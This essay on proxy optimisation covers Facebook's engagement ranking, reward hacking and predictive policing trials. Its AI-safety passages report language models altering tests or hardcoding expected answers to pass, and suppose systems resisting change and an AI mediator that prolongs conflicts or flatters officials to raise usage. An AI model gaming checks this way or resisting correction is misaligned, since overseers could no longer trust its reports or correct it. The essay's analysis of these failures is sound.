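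Even people who notice the problem may be unable to fix it. Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying “What failure looks like”*, argues that Christiano's scenario is a lasting disaster only if something prevents correction, and suggests five things that might. First, anyone who stopped using the systems could lose out to competitors. Clarke imagines a police chief who realises that minimising reported crime has perverse results but can't stop, because the department's figures would get worse and the chief's career would suffer. Second, those who profit from the systems could lobby against regulation. Third, people may not know for years whether life is getting better or worse. Fourth, society could become unable to function without the systems, as happens to the governments in the mediator story. Fifth, the systems might resist being changed.

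Clarke also thought tampering by software would be harder to catch than tampering by people, which was eventually discovered in the case of CompStat. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied that a machine-learning system is easier to inspect than a human mind. Replacing individual officers with software might therefore make the police no harder to check. Clarke agreed that his own point applied better to a single system that replaced a whole institution.

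The economist Robin Hanson raises a different objection in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*. Economists have long studied what happens when someone hires an agent whose knowledge and actions they can't fully observe. Their models usually assume perfectly rational agents, yet typically predict only limited losses for the employer. Hanson suspects that a 12-year-old monarch would be better off with more capable advisers.

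Hanson's objection is a reason not to assume that a more capable mediator must be more harmful. It doesn't rule out the problem, because most of these models describe situations quite unlike Christiano's. The research Hanson cites also finds that agents are harder to manage when more of what they know and do is hidden, as it would be from governments that could no longer understand their own treaties. In Colombia, soldiers didn't need exceptional intelligence to commit murder for combat-kill rewards, because the courts were weak and the soldiers could fake the number of combat kills.

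### Facebook's 2018 ranking change

Critch and Russell's story has not yet been tested on a real mediator, but social media companies have trained software on engagement for years. In January 2018 Facebook changed its News Feed, which ranks the posts each user sees, to favour what it called "meaningful social interactions". Mosseri (2018), then head of News Feed, described the aim in *Facebook Recently Announced a Major Update to News Feed; Here’s What’s Changing* as more connection with people and less time "consuming media in isolation".

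Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, reported on the company's internal documents for The Wall Street Journal. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, had presented the change as good for users' wellbeing and said he expected them to spend less time on Facebook. According to the documents, the company also made the change because comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017 and staff feared that people might eventually stop using the site.

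An internal scoring system gave one point for a like, five for an emoji reaction or a reshare without text, and 30 for a significant comment or a reshare with text. It adjusted the points for how closely the people were connected. Before that adjustment, a wedding photo with 200 likes and five long comments would score 350. A post that started a quarrel, with 20 likes, 40 angry reactions and 60 long comments, would score 2,020. The points measured how much people interacted but not whether they were congratulating or insulting each other.

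The change worked by the company's own measures. Time on the site fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but comments declined more slowly and the number of daily users mostly improved. According to KEYT, an internal note from November 2019 also credited the new metric with helping engagement. Posts from close friends and relatives were more trustworthy, and users found them more meaningful.

Facebook's researchers also found that publishers and political parties were turning to outrage because it drew comments and reshares. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the share of its posts that were negative had risen from half to 80% because of the change. Parties in Spain told the researchers that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. The company's data scientists wrote that misinformation, "toxicity" and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts.

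The parties had a motive to blame Facebook for their own tone, and the publishers who complained had lost traffic. In Spain, insults and threats on public political pages rose by 43% in 15 months, but the preceding clashes over Catalan independence could easily explain the rise. Facebook's own tests are better evidence. When staff reduced the boost for posts likely to be reshared in long chains, less false content about civic and health topics spread.

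Facebook made that change for those topics in spring 2020. The documents show that Zuckerberg didn't want to extend it if it would reduce engagement. A spokesperson told FOX Business that partisan divisions had been growing for decades and that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions (*Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history*).

That reply addresses the claim that the ranking created the divisions, but the claim in the memos was only that it made Facebook angrier. The ranking rewarded quarrels that people started, so people who wanted an audience started more. Unlike a racketeering mediator, it didn't have to create the quarrels itself.

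### Does changing the ranking change how people feel?

During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta randomly assigned Facebook and Instagram users to altered feeds. One experiment replaced the ranked feed with a chronological one. Others reduced reshares or showed fewer posts from like-minded sources. None had a detectable effect on *affective polarisation*, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own political side than towards the other. Facebook's own staff had singled out reshares for blame, so that result particularly challenges the view that they cause political hatred.

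These results are not conclusive, because each experiment changed what some users saw while politicians and publishers went on posting for everyone else. If the main harm came from parties making their posts angrier, as the Polish party described, changing a sample of feeds would not have undone it.

The other reason is that turning a ranking off may not undo the effects of having turned it on. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 users of X, formerly Twitter, to a ranked or a chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. People who switched to the ranked feed used X more and moved 0.12 standard deviations towards conservative positions on policy and current events. People who switched away from it didn't move back, partly because they still followed accounts they had found through it. Neither switch changed affective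 polarisation, so the experiment supports the Meta results on hostility, but it also shows that a ranking can influence opinions.

Experiments that target hostile posts directly have found larger effects than those that replaced the ranked feed with a chronological one, possibly because a chronological feed can still contain many insults. Piccardi and colleagues (2024), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, used a browser extension to move hostile posts up or down in people's X feeds. Seeing more of them made people colder towards the other party, and seeing fewer made people warmer, by about two degrees on a 100-degree scale after ten days. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) reports a controlled experiment in which a ranking that combined personalisation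 with a reward for engagement increased both polarisation and the reading of extreme material.

The longest of these tests ran for six months around the 2024 US election. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, assigned 9,386 people to the usual feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X or to one of five alternatives. One alternative favoured posts showing qualities such as curiosity and compassion, and another added news from reliable sources. On average, the alternatives narrowed the gap in warmth between the parties by about 1.5 degrees. This effect is small, but it equals about two and a half years of the gap's long-term growth in the United States.

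People with the alternative feeds spent about 22 seconds less a day on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit, but 19 seconds more on X. Calmer content doesn't always reduce use, so good settlements might sometimes bring officials back to a mediator trained on engagement. The experiment covered only desktop computers, and the participants leaned towards the Democrats. Stray and colleagues expect a larger effect if a platform adopted such a ranking for everyone, because people would adapt their posts to it.

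### From hostility to violence

None of these experiments measured physical violence. The 2024 experiment came closest, with a survey question about support for partisan violence, and the alternative feeds had no detectable effect on the answers. People can dislike their opponents more without wanting anyone to attack them, and most people who say they approve of an attack will never commit one. Researchers disagree about whether affective polarisation leads to political violence.

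An experiment of this size could hardly have detected a change in attacks. Suppose one user in 100,000 commits a politically motivated assault in six months. The expected number of assaults among 9,386 participants is then about 0.09, so even if a ranking doubled the rate, the experiment would probably record none. To study attacks, researchers would need to compare whole regions or countries where a platform changed its ranking at different times.

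By 2020 Facebook was already changing its reshare boost in a few countries, including Ethiopia and Myanmar, both of which have had severe ethnic violence. The company may have feared that angry posts would lead to attacks there, but the changes aren't evidence that the posts did. The internal findings support the claim that a ranking meant to improve wellbeing made political talk on Facebook more hostile, though they don't establish that more people were hurt.

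### Agents that game their reward

A program is *reward hacking* when it earns a high score in a way that defeats the score's purpose. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, an early systematic study, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained programs on nine flawed proxies in four simulated settings: road traffic, an epidemic, insulin treatment and a video game. They varied how capable the programs were, for example by making the neural networks larger or training them for longer.

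In the clearest case, neural networks of different sizes controlled a car joining a busy motorway. The true goal was short journeys for everyone, and the proxy was a high average speed. Smaller networks merged and slowed the other cars a little, while larger ones stopped the car on the slip road and left it there. Suppose nine cars are travelling at 60 miles an hour and a tenth wants to join. If it merges and all ten slow to 50, the average speed is 50. If it never moves, the average is 54, even though one driver never completes the journey.

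With five of the nine proxies, the true score fell as the programs became more capable. In four of those five cases, it dropped suddenly when a program switched to a different strategy, so a designer following the earlier trend would have had no warning. The force with 100 hours in the earlier example had the same difficulty, because its small pilot looked good, but its losses grew gradually.

In the epidemic case, the proxy counted health and the economy but left out political cost. Larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. The true score fell because the public might resent restrictions when few people were visibly ill, not because more people got sick. With the other four proxies, greater capability did not lower the true score. In the video game, programs rewarded for surviving while shooting as little as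 possible also earned more points as they improved. Whether greater capability made a flawed proxy worse therefore depended on the details of the proxy.

Those programs were small and worked only in simulations. In 2025 and 2026, developers and outside testers found reward hacking in language models that the public was already using. For example, when asked to write code that passed a set of tests, some models altered the tests or wrote code that recognised the test cases and returned the expected answers. Developers made particular tricks less common with better tests and training, but others continued to appear in more capable models.

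Racketeering is rewarded more slowly than cheating on a test. A model that alters a test exploits an existing flaw and gets its reward within minutes, while a mediator that complicated a treaty would have to wait months for the extra disputes. A company that trained a mediator by rewarding usage should still expect it to find shortcuts, but the first ones would probably be quicker, such as flattering the officials who log in. The mediator would be more likely to learn to complicate treaties if the company rewarded usage over a year instead of a day, which it might do in the belief that long-term use was a better sign of satisfied governments.

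## How reversal can be detected and prevented

A company that trains a mediator to maximise usage can't rely on usage figures to check whether the mediator is prolonging conflicts. Police departments have the same problem when they judge a programme by arrests or recorded crimes. To detect a reversal, both need a measure that the programme can change only by changing the violence itself.

### Counting injuries without relying on the police

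Suppose police watch 1,000 young men more closely and leave 1,000 similar men alone. Each group would normally commit 400 assaults a year, of which police would record 30%, or 120. Closer watching cuts the first group's assaults to 320 but raises the share that police record to 40%, so they record 128. The programme has reduced violence by a fifth, but recorded assaults are 7% higher. Recorded assaults can also fall when violence rises. If the programme increased assaults to 500 but made neighbours so wary of the police that only 20% were recorded, police would record 100.

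Hospitals treat gunshot wounds whether or not a police patrol was nearby. *Assessing the Gun Violence Archive and Public Police Data as Comprehensive Sources* searched public police data for 766 people treated for such wounds at Boston Medical Center between 2019 and 2023, and found 89.4% of them. Police records of other violence can be far less complete. In Khayelitsha, a township outside Cape Town, *Matching study using health and police datasets for characterising interpersonal violence* matched only 104 of 708 patients with violent injuries to a police report. The study matched people by name, so it may have missed some because of misspellings.

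A data source that always misses the same share of cases distorts comparisons very little. If Boston's police always missed a tenth of gunshot victims, their data would still show a doubling. The comparison can mislead if a programme changes the share missed, as in the example of the 1,000 men, and only a second source can reveal that change.

Hospital records have weaknesses too. They leave out people who die at the scene, so researchers need death records as well. Many American hospitals must tell the police about gunshot wounds, and a programme that made people more afraid of the police might lead some wounded people to avoid hospital. The national victim survey is too small to describe a single city, so a city could also pay for its own survey, preferably with interviewers who don't work for the police.

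### How many people a study needs

Even a perfect measure of violence won't reveal a reversal if the study is too small. The usual formula for the number of people needed in each of two groups is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is the risk without the programme and p₂ is the risk with it. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% if the programme makes no difference, and the 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real. About 0.7% of the people on Chicago's first list of likely victims were killed in a year. A study needs about 3,300 people in each group to detect a doubling of that risk to 1.4%.

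The list had 426 people. Suppose researchers had compared them with an identical group of 426 people whom the police had left off the list. If being listed doubled the risk of death, the researchers would have expected about six deaths in the listed group and three in the other, and they would have missed this difference about five times in six. They would have had an 80% chance of detecting the increase only if the list had raised the number of deaths from three to about 14.

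The table gives the number of people needed in each group for other outcomes and smaller effects. The first two risks come from the list's first year, and the third is invented.

| Outcome | Yearly risk | To detect a doubling | To detect a rise of a half | To detect a rise of a fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Killed | 0.7% | 3,300 | 11,100 | 61,000 |
| Shot | 4.7% | 460 | 1,600 | 8,700 |
| Arrested for violence | 20% | 80 | 290 | 1,700 |

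Researchers may therefore want to count arrests, which are common but depend on what the police do. Gunshot wounds in hospital records are a reasonable compromise. Researchers could also follow people for longer. Over five years, people on the list would have about a 3.5% risk of death, and a study with about 630 people in each group could detect a doubling of that risk if the effect lasted.

Some trials are much too small by this standard. Hampshire PCC's *Future Directions* (2026) describes a randomised trial in Southampton with 30 young people in the programme group. Staff may learn a good deal about running such a programme, but the trial could miss a serious change in violence in either direction.

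### When nobody carries out the plan

A programme can also show no effect because staff never delivered it. Chicago's commanders mostly ignored their list, so its evaluation provides little evidence of what would happen if police consistently acted on one.

England's largest trial of *focused deterrence* has a milder version of this problem. In this approach, police and community figures warn people involved in group violence that further violence will have serious consequences, and offer them help to stop. In *Another Chance Fund Focused Deterrence*, Brennan, McPherson and colleagues (2026) report randomly assigning 2,976 people in five places to the programme or a control group. About 73% of those assigned to the programme received it, and 29% of these accepted the help, so only about one in five of those assigned to the programme accepted help.

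If the support halved violence among those who accepted it and the warnings did nothing, violence in the whole group would fall by about a tenth. The researchers chose a trial size to detect a fall of a fifth, so they could easily miss this benefit. They could just as easily miss the harm if the support increased violence by half in the same people.

When some people assigned to a programme never take part, researchers can compare everyone assigned to it with everyone assigned to the control group, then scale up the difference to account for those who didn't participate. This works if the offer alone has no effect on people who turn it down, which is doubtful when the offer comes with a threat. Comparing only the people who accepted help with the control group would be a mistake, because people who accept may already be more ready to change.

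Officials can blame poor delivery for any disappointing result, so they should decide before a trial what would count as adequate delivery. Repeated failure to deliver is also a reason to doubt a programme, because one that works only with exceptional staff and funding may be of little use to an ordinary police force. Operation Shield, an earlier focused deterrence scheme in London, had such serious delivery problems that its evaluators never measured its effect.

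### Missing records in Avon and Somerset

Researchers also need to know whom a system scored and what staff did with the scores. Avon and Somerset Police, whose area includes Bristol, began exploring predictive models about a decade ago. In June 2026, Wilding and Burgess counted at least 23 of these models in *Police built a sprawling crime-prediction machine. Some results couldn’t be trusted*, an investigation for Liberty Investigates and WIRED. Some predicted who would commit burglary, miss a court date or suffer domestic abuse.

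Two models scored children in Bristol for their risk of sexual or criminal exploitation. Social workers used the scores to decide which children needed support, and police used them to look for possible abusers, according to The Bristol Cable's *Bristol data tools risked wrongly flagging victims and suspects* (2026). At first the models combined police records with council data such as school absence and rent arrears. Gary Davies, who led the joint team of council and police staff, recalls that social workers already knew most of the children with the highest scores.

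The police then wanted to score children across all five council areas the force covers. When they couldn't agree on data sharing with the other councils, they stopped using Bristol's data and relied on their own. Council staff noticed that some recent victims of sexual offences now scored lower than people who had committed burglaries. Girls whom staff knew to be at risk didn't appear in the results. That is what one would expect from police data alone, since a child can be in serious danger without being known to the police.

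The council had stopped using both models by June 2023. Around the same time, the non-profit Social Finance reviewed them and called the risk scores the "weakest element" of the database. Its reviewers tried to run their own tests but couldn't find the source code or the list of variables. Neither the council nor the police seems to have kept a record of why they abandoned the models.

Davies says staff didn't understand or value the scores and so didn't rely on them. If he is right, the scores probably did little harm or good. Debbie Watson, a professor at the University of Bristol who has studied the project since 2022, thinks the scores seriously affected some young people. Without the code, nobody can recalculate them. A child who went without help because of a low score would probably never find out.

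The force did keep figures on the accuracy of 13 models. Eticas, an auditing firm that also examined Spain's VioGén, reviewed more than 36,000 of them for WIRED and found that most of the models had low *precision*, the share of flagged people who go on to do what the model predicts. One burglary model's precision was below 10% for more than three years. The force replied that it had never used that model and that its software had kept auditing an old file automatically.

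The force's Offender Management App, which it still uses, is more precise. About three in four of the people it flags offend, but it flags only one in three of those who offend. If 300 people in a group of 1,000 were going to offend, the app would flag about 133 people. Of these, 100 would offend, and the app would miss the other 200 offenders.

A model can have low precision without being useless or harmful. If 1% of people commit burglary, a model with 10% precision is right ten times as often as picking names at random. But even a precise model may not reduce violence. Avon and Somerset's chief constable claimed that the force's software had cut crime, according to the BBC's *Apps cut crime in Avon and Somerset, claims police chief*. To test that claim, researchers would need each person's score on each date, a log of what officers did in response, and an independent count of later injuries.

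Avon and Somerset Police say they monitor their models and turn them off when appropriate. The force also says a dedicated ethics group reviews each project, but a spokesperson told WIRED that the group had never met because no model had raised a potential ethical issue. The force is now looking for an independent party to review its models.

### Better proxies and stopping rules

A department can make reversal less likely by tracking several proxies. Chicago, for example, could have tracked response times for all emergency calls as well as the number of gunshot alerts, and would have seen the delays. Neth agrees that using several proxies can help, but points out that they may still leave out something important that nobody can measure. Managers' priorities among the proxies also matter, since many of Colombia's commanders pressed for kills even though captures earned rewards too.

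Another remedy is to change the proxy over time. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the *sensitivity* of a feature as the gain in true utility from spending slightly more of the budget on it:

sensitivity = (∂u/∂s) ÷ (∂c/∂s)

A feature's sensitivity is the increase in true utility u from a small increase in the feature s, divided by the resulting increase in the cost c. At each stage, the proxy includes the features with the highest and lowest sensitivity, and the optimiser keeps the rest fixed, so resources move from where they do the least good to where they do the most. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this leads to the best achievable state if their compactness condition holds.

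In the earlier example of the force with 100 hours, this method would shift hours to stops until it reached the best split. Neth objects that headquarters would have to know the sensitivity of both activities at every step, and would have little need for a proxy if it did.

Neth thinks a more modest strategy, which he calls "chill optimization", is plausible for public policy. Officials pursue the best proxy they have, stop if things get worse, and then look for a better one. They only need to know whether the true outcome is improving or getting worse. Neth acknowledges that even this can be hard to tell, because harm may take time to appear or have another cause. Officials may also have legal or institutional reasons to carry on.

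Random variation also makes it hard to decide when to end a programme. The invented city with 1,000 street injuries a year would average about 83 a month. Suppose that patrols cut this average to 75, but the city has promised to end them after any month with more than 83 injuries. Random variation would give the city a nearly nine in ten chance of ending these useful patrols within a year. If the city instead set the limit at 110, patrols that raised injuries by a tenth would probably continue all year.

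Harm is easier to detect in a yearly total than in monthly figures. After a year, harmful patrols of this kind would have led to about 1,100 injuries instead of 1,000, a bigger difference than chance would normally produce. But the city wouldn't know that there would have been 1,000 injuries without the patrols. To estimate that number, it would need to compare the patrolled streets with similar streets that it had randomly chosen to leave as they were.

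Medical researchers often agree on a stopping rule before a trial starts and have an independent committee review the results as they come in. Police forces could do the same, so that commanders whose careers depend on a programme would not decide whether to stop it. If the programme uses software that learns from patrol findings, the force would also need to correct the data for where officers had patrolled.

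Testing an action before using it everywhere is safer still. A city with 40 police districts could start in ten chosen by lottery and compare them with the other 30 before adding ten more. Each expansion needs its own comparison, because an action that helps on a small scale can do harm on a large one, as extra stops did in the example of the 100 hours. Comparing whole districts would also reveal some effects that a trial with individuals misses, such as residents becoming less willing to call the police.

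### Jobs and therapy in Chicago

In *Predicting and Preventing Gun Violence*, Bhatt, Heller and colleagues (2023) tested a very different response to a high risk score, a programme called READI Chicago. It offered men 18 months of subsidised work, together with group cognitive behavioural therapy in which they practised less harmful responses to dangerous situations. The programme found the men through an algorithm that used arrest and victimisation records, through local outreach workers, and among people leaving prison or jail. The researchers randomly assigned 2,456 men to receive an offer or join a control group that could use other services.

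The programme found men in great danger. Before the trial, 35% had been shot, and they averaged more than 17 arrests each. Over the next 20 months, the control group had 11 shooting or homicide victimisations for every 100 men, 52 times the rate for an average Chicagoan. Without the programme, the men in the study would have accounted for about 6% of the city's shooting and homicide victims. Even so, 55% of those who received an offer turned up for at least a day.

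The effect on violence is less clear. The main outcome, chosen in advance, was an index that gave equal weight to being shot or killed, arrests for shootings or homicides, and arrests for other serious violence. The index improved slightly among participants, by 0.049 standard deviations, but this could easily be due to chance.

When the three outcomes are analysed separately, participants had 65% fewer arrests for shootings and homicides than similar men in the control group. This difference is of borderline statistical significance on its own, and is not significant after adjusting for the three tests. Participants were also victims of shootings and homicides 12% less often and had 11% more arrests for other serious violence, but both estimates are very uncertain.

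Bhatt and colleagues also weighted each crime by its cost to society. By that measure, the programme halved the harm and saved between $182,000 and $916,000 per participant, at least four times the programme's cost. This result is encouraging but depends heavily on the most expensive crimes. Arrests for shootings and homicides fell by 2.2 per 100 participants, or roughly 15 arrests in total if half of the men received offers.

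The men referred by outreach workers did much better, with arrests for shootings and homicides falling by 79% and victimisations by 43%. The researchers had planned to compare the three referral routes, which makes these results more credible than a pattern noticed afterwards. However, after adjustment, the fall in victimisations was just short of statistical significance at the usual 5% level.

Bhatt and colleagues aren't certain why this group benefited more. The algorithm's referrals had higher predicted risk on average. But among men with similar predicted risk, those chosen by outreach workers were usually more likely to be involved in gun violence later, so the workers evidently knew things that weren't in the records. Staff also said they screened out men who weren't "ready" to change, which is a rough judgement of how much the programme would help them. Violence fell only among the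 outreach referrals whom the algorithm also rated as high risk, so the two methods may work best together.

### What the trials of focused deterrence can show

Focused deterrence has a longer record than READI, but most of the evidence comes from weaker designs. *Focused deterrence strategies effects on crime* (Braga, Weisburd and Turchan, 2019) reviewed 24 evaluations, 19 of which reported at least one noteworthy fall in crime. On average the fall was moderate, and no study found that crime had moved to surrounding areas. But none of the evaluations was a randomised trial, and the more rigorous ones found smaller effects.

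Brennan and colleagues conclude that this evidence doesn't justify calling the approach effective. Cities often start such programmes when violence is exceptionally high and would tend to fall anyway. Evaluators may also be less likely to publish disappointing results. Only four formal evaluations of the more than 25 British programmes have been published. In Glasgow, weapon possession offences fell but police-recorded serious violence didn't change.

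In a small randomised trial in Thames Valley, the 45 young people assigned to the programme averaged 1.24 violent offences in six months, compared with 1.73 in the control group, a difference that could be due to chance. But a measure that gave more weight to serious crimes showed a statistically significant improvement.

The evidence for the approach has since become stronger. *Focused deterrence can reduce crime* (2026) updates the earlier review and includes randomised trials for the first time. Nine of its 50 evaluations are randomised. It also finds persistent problems with delivering the programmes as designed and keeping them going.

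The English trial should add much useful evidence, but it measures violence with police data, which could mislead if police watch people in the programme more closely. Hospital records would help resolve this. The final report is due in late 2027, according to the Youth Endowment Fund's *Focused Deterrence*.

### Better tools, more help, or no individual scores

Many police leaders want to improve the tools. Andy Marsh, a former chief constable of Avon and Somerset, now runs the College of Policing, which sets standards for forces in England and Wales. He wants to test AI tools rigorously and spread the ones that work. Supporters of this view can argue that without the software, officers would still choose whom to visit, but probably less consistently and with fewer records. Bristol's experience also suggests that some failures are fixable, because staff lost confidence in the scores after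 the police removed the council's data.

Others would keep the predictions but respond to them with help instead of policing. A mistaken score then leads to an unnecessary job offer rather than a police visit. READI is the best evidence that such a programme can find and engage men at very high risk. UChicago Crime Lab (2025) cites randomised trials of other community programmes that significantly reduced involvement in violence. But help doesn't remove the danger if the police deliver it. The officers who visited Robert McDaniel in Chicago offered him help too, and he believes their visit led to him being shot.

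In *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023), Angelina Wang, Sayash Kapoor, Solon Barocas and Arvind Narayanan examine systems that use machine learning to predict something about a person's future and then make a decision about that person based on the prediction. They argue that these systems share flaws that better engineering usually can't remove. An accurate prediction may not lead to a good decision, because it doesn't show what effect the decision will have. The data measure something other than what officials care about, and they come from a different population or period than the one in which the system is used. Social outcomes are also hard to predict, and the systems perform better for some groups than for others.

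Wang and colleagues add that people need a way to contest decisions, which uses up much of the time and money automation was supposed to save. People also change their behaviour to suit the score. Since these problems recur in very different fields, the researchers think developers should have to show that a system avoids them before anyone uses it. A city that accepted this argument could still offer help to everyone treated for a gunshot wound, or to everyone in the most violent neighbourhoods, without scoring anyone.

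These positions differ partly over values, such as how much unjustified suspicion is tolerable. They also imply different results if a city offered the same jobs and therapy to men chosen by an algorithm, by outreach workers or by a simple rule, such as having been shot in the past year. If offers to the men chosen by the algorithm prevented many more gunshot wounds than offers to the others, that would support the case for better tools. If the simple rule did as well, the algorithm's scores would add little except the risk of misuse.

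READI comes close to this test, but it didn't include a simple rule, and each route brought in different kinds of men. Its results favour combining the algorithm with human judgement, which supporters of better tools and of more help can both welcome. They also partly support Wang and colleagues, because a high score alone didn't identify the men who benefited. A trial comparing help alone with help plus police warnings, among the same kind of high-risk men, would address the remaining disagreement about the role of the police.

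### Current rules and government plans

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned the use of AI to assess a person's risk of committing a crime solely by profiling them or evaluating their personality traits. Police may still use AI to support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime if that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts linked to the crime.

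Because of the word "solely", a force could argue that its system is lawful if it also uses evidence of specific offences. The ban is about people who might commit crimes, so it doesn't cover scores for potential victims, such as the first version of Chicago's list, and it generally doesn't cover forecasts about places. The Act classes police tools that assess a person's risk of becoming a victim as high-risk, so they are legal but subject to duties such as record-keeping and human oversight. Those duties take effect later than the ban. They could prevent another case of missing records, but the Act doesn't require police to show that a system reduces violence.

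The Act doesn't bind police forces in Britain. Liberty's *Predictive policing* calls for an overarching British law on police technology and a regulator with the power to enforce it. Meanwhile, the government is expanding police use of AI through PoliceAI, a new body within the College of Policing that will help all 43 forces in England and Wales adopt the technology. Wilding and Burgess give its funding as £75 million, while Open Rights Group's *Safety Not Surveillance Bristol Townhall* says the Home Office announced £115 million in January 2026.

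In February 2026 the Ministry of Justice announced that it would use machine learning to identify children at risk so that services could intervene early. The Bristol Cable notes that the technology is strikingly similar to what Bristol had already tried.

In 2025 the civil liberties group Statewatch revealed that the ministry was also working on a "Homicide Prediction Project", since renamed "Sharing data to improve risk assessment". The ministry said the project was only for research and used data on people with convictions. Statewatch said documents it had obtained showed that the project also used data on people without convictions. Murder is so rare that it would be hard for any such tool to predict. England and Wales have roughly one homicide a year for every 100,000 people, so someone 100 times more likely than average to kill would have only about a one in 1,000 chance of killing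 in a given year.
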